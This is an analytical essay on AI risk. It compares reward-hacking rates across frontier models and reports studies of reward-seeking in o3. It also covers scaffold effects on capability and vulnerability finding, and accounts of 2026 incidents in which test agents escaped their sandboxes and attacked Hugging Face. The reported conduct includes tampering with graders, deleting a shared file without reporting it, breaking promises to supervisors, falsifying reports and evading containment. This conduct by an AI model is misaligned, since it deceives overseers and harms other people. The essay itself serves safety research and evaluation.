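The second premise is about why equally capable models cause different amounts of harm. People who use it to argue for redirecting safety work need a claim about how much harm the models cause, rather than why the amount differs between them.

Suppose there are ten models, with strengths from 1 to 10, and people run each one in two scaffolds. A model's risk equals its strength in the cautious scaffold and twice its strength in the permissive one. Then the weaker developers catch up, and all ten models reach a strength of 10 while the scaffolds stay the same.

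| | Strengths from 1 to 10 | All strengths at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the cautious scaffold | 5.5 | 10 |
| Average risk in the permissive scaffold | 11 | 20 |
| Average risk overall | 8.25 | 15 |
| Share of the variation (variance) due to scaffolds alone | 27% | 100% |

After the models converge, all the variation in risk comes from scaffolds, so an analyst comparing incidents across companies would find that the choice of model made no difference. Yet average risk has risen by 82%, entirely because of training.

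Geneticists know this problem. If a farmer plants mixed seed in a perfectly even field, all the differences in height between the plants are genetic, but the soil still matters, because poor soil could have stunted every plant.

The example supports part of the case for working on use. Replacing a permissive scaffold with a cautious one removes 5.5 points of risk on average before the models converge and 10 points afterwards, so better scaffolds remove more risk when models are stronger. But the example multiplies each model's risk by its scaffold's multiplier, so the same is true of better training. Cutting either every model's risk or every scaffold's multiplier by 10% would lower average risk from 15 to 13.5.

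### Equally capable models that behave differently

The invented example favors the second premise by assuming that equally capable models pose equal risk. Real models also differ in propensity, meaning what they tend to do rather than what they can do.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives a small-scale example of two models that were about equally able to cheat but differed in how often they did. Reward hacking means satisfying the check on a task while defeating its purpose, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of such exploits and then tested them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

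The spread is much wider among frontier models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a benchmark of reward hacking on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each agent goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

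| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

There are so few scenarios that the order of the top few models could be chance. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

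Ability could explain some of the difference in cheating rates. The companies with the lowest rates, OpenAI and Anthropic, also have the strongest models, and an agent that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat. The most generous assumption for this explanation is that agents always cheat when they can't do a task honestly, and never otherwise. GPT-6.2 Astra would then be unable to do 0.8% of the tasks honestly and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, so Astra's odds of honest success would be about 209 times as high as Flash's.

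That is a very large gap in ability. On CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI placed eight months behind the frontier. The previous Gemini Flash model was about five months behind in August, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so eight months is a reasonable guess for the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ability would then account for a factor of about 14, leaving a factor of 15 for everything else. This estimate is rough because the two sets of tasks are different, but the assumption behind it is so generous that ability probably accounts for less.

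Other results from the tracker also suggest that ability is not the main cause. If it were, the same models should do well on every safety test. But Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The open-weight models also cheated less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, although open-weight models are generally less capable than closed ones.

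More worryingly, the best models may be better at hiding what they do. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that evaluators usually rely on people or other language models to spot reward hacking, and that both can miss it. It therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent used them. Models' own reports are also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

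Gray Swan keeps its test items private and pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason not to offend them, though it has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Even if the lowest scores understate how often agents cheat, the high ones are hard to dismiss, because cheating detected in half of an agent's runs is not well hidden.

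### How training produces the tendency to cheat

Reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat whatever scores well. If a task has a loophole, an attempt that uses it can score as well as an honest one, and training then makes the model more likely to use it again. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that frontier developers began to run into this problem as they used more reinforcement learning on complex tasks such as software development.

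A model could learn a few tricks this way and otherwise remain honest. It could also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader will reward and producing that. The two outcomes are hard to tell apart, because a model with this habit behaves exactly like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honest work.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows its users or its grader. The researchers take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If the model follows users, each copy should use more of the style its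 own documents say users prefer than the other copy does. If it follows the grader, each should use more of the style the grader prefers. The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, a user or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified the right one.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions favored the grader more when it conflicted with the user, the company's leadership or European law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

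The same method works for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs that tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version can look very dishonest or quite honest, depending on what it believes about its grader. In both cases it believes OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

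The evidence has gaps. Two of the four main programming tests showed a clear increase over training, but the other two gave mixed results. OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and safety training might have reduced the effect. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's developers have far less compute than OpenAI, so the effect may depend on a longer or different training run. On current evidence, reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward but doesn't always.

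Training on outright cheating has a stronger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Swapping the grader's preference moved gpt-oss-120b's choice of code style by 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Faisal also mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

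There may be a general reason to expect more of this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

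For example, suppose a lab can run 10,000 training attempts. If it spreads them evenly over 10 environments, the model has 1,000 attempts to practice a trick that works in only one of them. If it spreads them over 1,000 environments, the model has only 10. The habit of working out what the grader checks is useful in every environment, so the model has 10,000 attempts to practice it either way. Labs need varied training to build agents that can do many jobs, so adding environments could make models both more capable and more inclined to please graders. If every lab did this, risk would rise at all of them, and comparing labs would not reveal the increase.

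Højmark and colleagues' results also make Gray Swan's harder to interpret. A model that seeks reward and suspects a test may behave well because it thinks the test rewards good behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate shows that OpenAI can train an agent that rarely cheats under these conditions, but not why it refrains. A useful experiment would be to run Gray Swan's scenarios on copies of Astra with opposite beliefs about the grader. If the rate stayed near 1% in both copies, the low score would be much more reassuring.

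### What instructions and teammates change

Much of the second premise still holds, because the same model can cheat rarely in one setting and constantly in another.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5%, reducing the odds of cheating by a factor of about five. Claude Opus 5.5's odds in Gray Swan's tests are about four times lower than Claude Opus 5's, so a few sentences of instructions can reduce the odds as much as the step from one model to the next.

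But instructions did not always help. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when warned. Some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the computers that ran the test, which is arguably worse. How well an instruction works depends on how the developer trained the model to respond to it.

Other agents can have an even larger influence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When an agent saw that a teammate had cheated and that the reviewer had accepted the work, it cheated 94% of the time. Many agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later, on a new problem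 with an empty record: 70% did so, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty.

A company may therefore learn little about how a team of agents will behave from one agent's low score when it works alone. Vaid's results also suggest that companies could fix this without training, by removing cheats from the shared record before other agents see them. But an agent that copies a teammate's cheat 94% of the time has a weakness that better training might also correct. Context and training both affect how agents behave, and a large effect from one isn't evidence that the other has a small effect.

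### Whether one careful developer still makes a difference

The third premise is true of some harms and false of others, depending on whether the person causing the harm picks the model on purpose.

An attacker can choose the least careful developer. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 69% chance against Neon. If the two models were equally useful to the attacker, OpenAI could halve Astra's rate and the attacker would still use Neon. Once an open-weight model is as useful, better safeguards at either company make little difference to a determined attacker.

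Accidents work differently, because most people don't seek out the model most likely to cause one. Suppose two developers' agents each do half of all the work, and one cheats on 0.8% of tasks while the other cheats on 62.8%. Cheating then affects 31.8% of tasks, about half the 62.8% it would affect if the first developer had trained its agent as badly as the second. A careful developer therefore reduces this kind of harm in proportion to how much people use its models, even if its rivals do nothing.

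A third kind of harm needs only one failure, such as an agent that escapes its developer's control and can't be stopped. One careful developer can't prevent this alone, but the remedy would be for every developer to train carefully. So even where the third premise is true, it doesn't follow that safety work should move away from training.

The premise also leaves out the time before rivals catch up, including any months in which a lab uses a model only internally. During that time, the lab's training and security are the only limits on what the model does. New capabilities also keep arriving, so even if rivals lag by only a few months, labs never all have the same capabilities at once. For example, a lab that gains a new capability every three months and keeps each to itself for six always has two that no other lab has.

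Much can go wrong in that time even if no model is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have models far stronger than the ones they sell. Korzekwa (2023) objected early on to policies that treat AI like an ordinary product, arguing in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that they neglect the difficulty of creating powerful AI safely. A rule that applies only when a company sells a model comes too late to prevent damage the model does while it is still in the company's own data centre.

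Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a lab's own staff are users too. The lab controls an unreleased model from the outside by deciding which networks it can reach, which files it can change and who watches it. This is a good reason to begin safety work on use before release, but not to rely on that work alone, because a new model may be able to get around restrictions that contained its predecessor, and whether it tries depends on its propensities.

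### The version that survives

The argument holds for deliberate misuse of a capability that has already spread. When several developers offer the capability, and at least one has weak safeguards or has published its model's weights, further safeguards on the other models do little to prevent misuse. Money and effort will usually do more good if spent on email filters, software fixes and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about phishing.

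The argument does not hold for harm that comes from an agent's own behaviour, or for capabilities that only one or two labs have. In these cases, better training and better control of use each reduce harm that the other does not prevent. The fourth step should therefore call for more work on systems and use, without reducing work on training.

The stronger version of the argument could still become true. Models from different developers would need to converge on a low propensity to misbehave, as well as on similar abilities, and that propensity would have to stay low when the models believe that nobody is grading them. The remaining risk from released agents would then depend mostly on what people connect them to and how many they run. Developers are a long way from that, with their models' cheating rates ranging from 0.8% to 62.8% on the same tasks.

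## How much scaffolding adds to a model

Changing the scaffold around a model can change its test score by less than 1 percentage point or by more than 40. The choice of scaffold has mattered more than the choice of model in studies that compared similar models, and less in studies that compared good scaffolds. On narrow tasks, a good scaffold can help a weaker model outperform a stronger one, but people can usually use a good scaffold with the stronger model too.

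### One coding task in three scaffolds

A model only turns text into more text. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a scaffold as the procedures that determine what input the model receives, how its actions take effect and when the run ends. In practice, a scaffold consists of instructions, tools, memory, retries, checks, a limit on time or text, and sometimes parallel agents.

A task from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun the code behind published studies, shows what most of these parts do. The agent has to run a program that sorts data into classes and report its AUC, a measure of how well it separates them. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, compared two models on this task, each in three scaffolds:

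| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent (made for this benchmark) | Failed: submitted a number from the web | Passed |
| The model developer's own | Passed | Failed: ran out of time |
| OpenCode (open-source) | Passed | Passed |

The agent received a question and the study's code, data and README file, but no instructions for running the code. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 used its web search tool to look up the study's published results and submitted an AUC from the wrong experiment. Without that tool, it would have had to repair the links or give up. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same tools and repaired the links.

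In the other scaffolds, the program started and then crashed because the path to the working folder was longer than the operating system allows for one kind of connection. Both models worked this out and changed one setting, which they could do because the scaffolds showed them the error message and let them try again. Between steps, a model retains only the information the scaffold gives it again, so a scaffold that trimmed long error messages to save space could have turned these passes into failures.

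In CORE-Agent, a rule that every answer must come from the agent's own run would have helped GPT-5.4 by rejecting the number from the web. Other studies link checking to success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that tested their code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving a software task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Some of this may be because agents on easy tasks are more likely to produce something to check.

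In the last failure, Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's scaffold, fixed the crash and computed the right AUC, but the 45-minute limit expired before the scaffold collected the answer.

Parallel agents made no clear difference. Nadgir and colleagues let GPT-5.4 run up to one, three, six or nine helper agents at once, and it scored 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4% respectively on the whole benchmark. These scores differ by at most two of the 39 tasks. Rerunning one program may also leave little work to divide among helpers.

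### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

An early attempt to put a size on such gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, so they converted every improvement into extra training compute:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
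2. Measure its score p* with the technique added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

For example, researchers taught Toolformer, a small model, to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

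Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. An agent scaffold in which a model gave subtasks to copies of itself had a gain above 10 on short programming problems, though it cost about 80 times as much to run. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rate used earlier for the leading labs, a gain of 5 is worth about seven months of progress and a gain of 10 is worth about ten and a half months. That is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models trail. A follower with a much better scaffold could in principle close the whole gap on such a task until the leader adopted the scaffold too.

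These figures are now out of date, and they were rough at the time. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a gain on one kind of task is weak evidence of a gain on others. For instance, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests.

### Same model, different scaffold, and the reverse

More recent studies vary the model and the scaffold separately. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 software tasks. Dan and colleagues did the same with three open-weight models on 642 tasks. The table gives the difference between the best and worst score when only one of the two changes:

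| Study | Same model, different scaffold | Same scaffold, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.5 to 13 points | 2.5 to 5 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 0.9 to 7.5 points | 6.1 to 12.5 points |
| Nadgir and colleagues | 7.6 to 43.6 points | 2.5 to 48.7 points |

The first two rows disagree mostly because of what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and they deliberately stripped their weakest scaffold of retries, checks and any way to shorten old text. Without that scaffold, the spread between scaffolds falls to between 1.5 and 9 points, which is much closer to the spread between models. Dan and colleagues compared three working scaffolds that people actually use, and one of their models, Inkling, was clearly weaker than the others. In their data, the model accounted for 2.7% of the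 variation in success and the scaffold for 0.3%. (Which task it was accounted for 32%.)

So the ratio between the two spreads depends heavily on the sample, and choosing near-identical models makes any scaffold look important. The security company Aikido overlooks this in *mythos vs harness*. It cites an experiment in which the best scaffold passed four times as many tests as the worst, and contrasts this with a gap of about one percentage point between leading models on standard coding benchmarks. The two numbers come from different tests, and leading models already score close to the maximum on many coding benchmarks.

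Dan and colleagues' scores are also close to the maximum, which could hide an effect of the scaffold, so they picked out 51 hard tasks. Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45 of these depending on the scaffold, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44, and Inkling solved 21 to 32. The scaffold still made little difference to how many tasks the two stronger models solved. However, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

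Nadgir and colleagues' results show that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, so no single figure can describe it. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent, its worst scaffold, and 94.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, scoring 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 outscored Opus 4.5 by 18 points in CORE-Agent, but the two scored the same in OpenCode. The models' reasoning settings also varied between some of these runs. On a web-browsing test, Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another.

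Researchers disagree about whether such mismatches generally change how models rank. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations in which the order of models reversed between scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which scores shifted but the order stayed stable. Small samples produce some reversals by chance. For example, in one of Zhang and colleagues' scaffolds, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts.

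The largest analysis, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle whether models or scaffolds matter more. It reanalysed almost 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and found about even odds on which accounts for more of the variation in overall success. It also estimated how closely the ranking of models under one scaffold matches the ranking under another, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench. Adding more tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty, which comes from having tested so few scaffolds.

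### Whether a scaffold can make up for a weaker model

On some tasks it plainly can. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weak one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were puzzles about what characters know, believe and want. Each strong model saw 195 solved examples, wrote a scaffold, tested it and revised it. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 puzzles:

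| Model and scaffold | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of 57 scaffolds | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best scaffold | 91% |

The larger model had no scaffold, so the table doesn't show that a small model can beat a large one on equal terms. But Qian and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same human-designed scaffold. The two models scored 49% and 76% alone, and 93.9% and 94.1% in the scaffold, so the scaffold removed almost all of the difference between them on these puzzles.

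This was possible because the puzzles are regular. About half of the automatically written scaffolds contained ordinary code that worked out some answers by fixed rules, which left the model using them with less to do. The strong model had in effect done that reasoning in advance and written it as a program. Ability can therefore pass from a strong model to a weak one through scaffolding as well as distillation, and scaffolding requires no training. It probably works much less well on tasks that can't be reduced to rules, and even among these puzzles, the scaffolds did worst on those with the most deeply nested beliefs.

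Some evidence suggests that stronger models need less help from scaffolding. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, automatically written scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score by 26 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 11. They slightly lowered Gemini's scores on two of the four sets of puzzles, which it had already handled well. Inkling's greater sensitivity to the scaffold in Dan and colleagues' study also supports this view.

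*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied less between scaffolds for newer models, but most of this narrowing may come from better scaffolds replacing bad ones, not from models needing them less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the spread was only about 4 points, but that comparison left out the weakest of the old scaffolds. SWE-agent with added tools, which appears in both comparisons, trailed the best scaffold by 4.6 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 4.4 points with the Opus models.

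Other results suggest that elaborate scaffolds help strong models most. Davidson and colleagues noted that many techniques worked only once a model was large enough. According to Aikido, security staff at Mozilla found that each stronger model improved the results of the same scaffold. Both patterns can be true if different parts of a scaffold do different jobs. Rules that tidy up an answer's format help a weak model more than a strong one, which seldom gets the format wrong. A scaffold that has the model plan, search at length and review the results is useful only if the model can do each of those things fairly well.

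Models may also learn to do what scaffolds now do for them. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which student models learned to work without a scaffold. Students the same size as the scaffolded teacher never quite matched it, but students that were larger or reasoned longer narrowed or closed the gap. The paper explains the gap mathematically, relying on an unproved but widely held assumption about computational complexity. A model that writes only a short chain of reasoning can do only limited computation, while a scaffold can keep searching for as long as the problem requires.

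### Could smaller models have found what Mythos found?

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview started a dispute about how much scaffolding adds to a model. The company had credited Mythos Preview with finding decades-old flaws, including one from 1998 in the operating system OpenBSD. The security researcher Niels Provos replied in APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) that much of the ability comes from the scaffold. He built a workflow for finding flaws, ran it with publicly available commercial models, and found the OpenBSD flaw again.

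However, Provos had pointed the workflow at the code that contained the flaw, which made the task much easier than finding the flaw unaided. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is flawed. A model recognises the flaw 90% of the time when it reads that function, but it also raises a false alarm on 2% of sound functions. If someone shows it the flawed function, it looks almost as good as an expert. If it has to search the whole program, it raises about 200 false alarms. A model with the same 90% success rate and a false alarm rate of 0.01% would raise about one.

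A scaffold can make up some of this difference by testing every alarm and discarding those it can't confirm. This takes more computing, and the model still has to be able to run the tests. Provos found that a smaller model could not run his workflow at all. But Aikido reports that he found an 18-year-old flaw in a popular software library and then got comparable results with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model.

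A fairer test gives every model the same scaffold and a whole program to search. The security company Hacktron ran such a test with eight models on one open-source web application. Its *open weight models vs frontier models* reports that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by a narrow margin. One web application is a small sample, and an operating system is a harder target. Hacktron also sells the scaffold it used. The evidence so far supports Provos's claim that scaffolds make widely available models much better at finding flaws, but it doesn't show that, without a hint, those models would have found what Mythos Preview found.

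### What one scaffold and one budget miss

A safety test usually runs a model in one scaffold with a fixed budget. People who use the model later can try other scaffolds, use a larger budget, and keep whatever works. The test can therefore understate what they will be able to do with the model.

Nadgir and colleagues' data suggest how large the error is. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode, but its result differed between the two scaffolds on 12 tasks, so it failed only one task in both. A tester with either scaffold would report 82%, while a user who tried both, and could tell a right answer from a wrong one, would get 97%. The model would also have solved some extra tasks if run twice in the same scaffold, since agents don't behave identically each time. People who attack software can often tell whether an attempt has worked, so the higher figure is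 the relevant one for them.

The shortfall can be larger when the tester's set-up is poor. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a forecast that used two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, 33% with little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot. The odds of success were about three times as high with more effort. CAISI measured roughly the same advantage for Claude Opus 4.6 over DeepSeek V4 Pro, though on different tests.

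Budgets are harder to correct for, because a larger budget helps only some of the time. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures and found that 17 were timeouts, but in 14 of those the agent was repeatedly trying fixes that didn't work. In Dan and colleagues' study, the typical failed run had already produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting brought no improvement in 21 of 36 comparisons. A tester can check whether the budget matters by running the same model at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest one, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

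Scaffolds can also make a model look more capable than it is. When Dan and colleagues allowed internet access, one frontier model copied published solutions in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the source, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities should therefore vary the scaffold and read the records of successful runs to check how the agent succeeded.

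Even careful testers can't try scaffolds that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. The developer of a closed model can keep the buffer fairly small, since it can repeat the tests when a better scaffold appears and tighten its safeguards if necessary. The developer of an open-weight model can't tighten safeguards on copies people have already downloaded, so its buffer must be large enough at release to allow for years of better scaffolds.

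## Wide deployment, integration and shared failures

Besides its scaffold, how much harm a model does depends on how widely people deploy it and what they connect it to. Harm can be roughly estimated as the number of uses, times the share that go wrong, times the average damage when one does. Wider deployment increases the number of uses, and integration mostly increases the damage.

Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100,000. If ten million people each use it to draft one letter, about 100 letters contain such a mistake, and most of the senders lose a little time or are slightly embarrassed. If one hospital lets the same system change 1,000 prescriptions a day, a serious mistake happens about once every 100 days, but it may injure a patient.

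### How a rare failure becomes a frequent one

OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026.

Suppose each of OpenAI's users makes ten requests a week, and the model does something harmful in one request out of a million. It would then produce 12,000 harmful responses a week. A test of 10,000 requests before release would have a 1% chance of producing one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about three million requests. So a developer could test carefully, see nothing wrong, and still have thousands of failures in the first week. A rival with an equally good model and 12 million users would have 120 a week.

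Wide deployment also helps a developer find failures, because a fault that appears 12,000 times a week is hard to miss if someone is looking for it. The developer of a closed model can then fix it for every customer at once.

Failures are much harder to recover from when they happen together, even if the average number is the same. Suppose 10,000 companies use one model to pay invoices, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies have one each year, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, such as a bad update, there are none in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other year. The average is still 100 a year, but in the bad year no unaffected company can take over the work. Convergence in capability could reduce this danger by letting companies spread their work over several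 equally good models, but only if those models fail at different times and for different reasons.

### Who runs open-weight models

Nobody can count the users of open-weight models accurately, because a downloaded copy sends no usage figures to its developer. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that run Chinese open-weight models. One of the committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributes the models' wide use to low cost, easy customization and performance close to the frontier, and says that no American open-weight model competes at the same price.

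The committees cited as examples Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the three companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports from the investigation that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, and that one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. It also reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

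At Airbnb's volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 29 times a year. Alibaba doesn't run the model, so it would see none of these failures, and Airbnb has to find and fix them itself.

The committee chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. The comparison is fair with respect to dependence, since a company that has customized a model and built software around it can't replace it quickly. It is weaker with respect to control, because a downloaded model can run without any connection to its developer.

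More specifically, the committee worries that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect. If a popular model had such a hidden flaw, many customized copies would probably inherit it, and companies that seem to use separate systems could fail together. Three companies chosen as illustrations aren't enough to show how common that situation is.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

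The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence on integration, because investigators published detailed accounts of them. In July, OpenAI tested several models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them offline and apart from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

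Much of the trouble started with impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but believed that a grader would read their records and reject those answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

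OpenAI traces part of this behavior to training. In a later review, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of these attempts earned a reward. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and thinks this is why agents without the tool began to leave each other messages elsewhere. METR did not examine how the behavior arose in training, because that was outside the agreed scope, so OpenAI is the only source for this part of the account.

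The test's set-up also contributed. Some agents could work for days, and OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents shared a service for installing software, which had its own internet access. They used it as a message board, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

People also missed chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

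### The Claude models that left their tests

In Anthropic's four incidents, which covered seven test runs, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside company. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a human configuration error had left the connection open.

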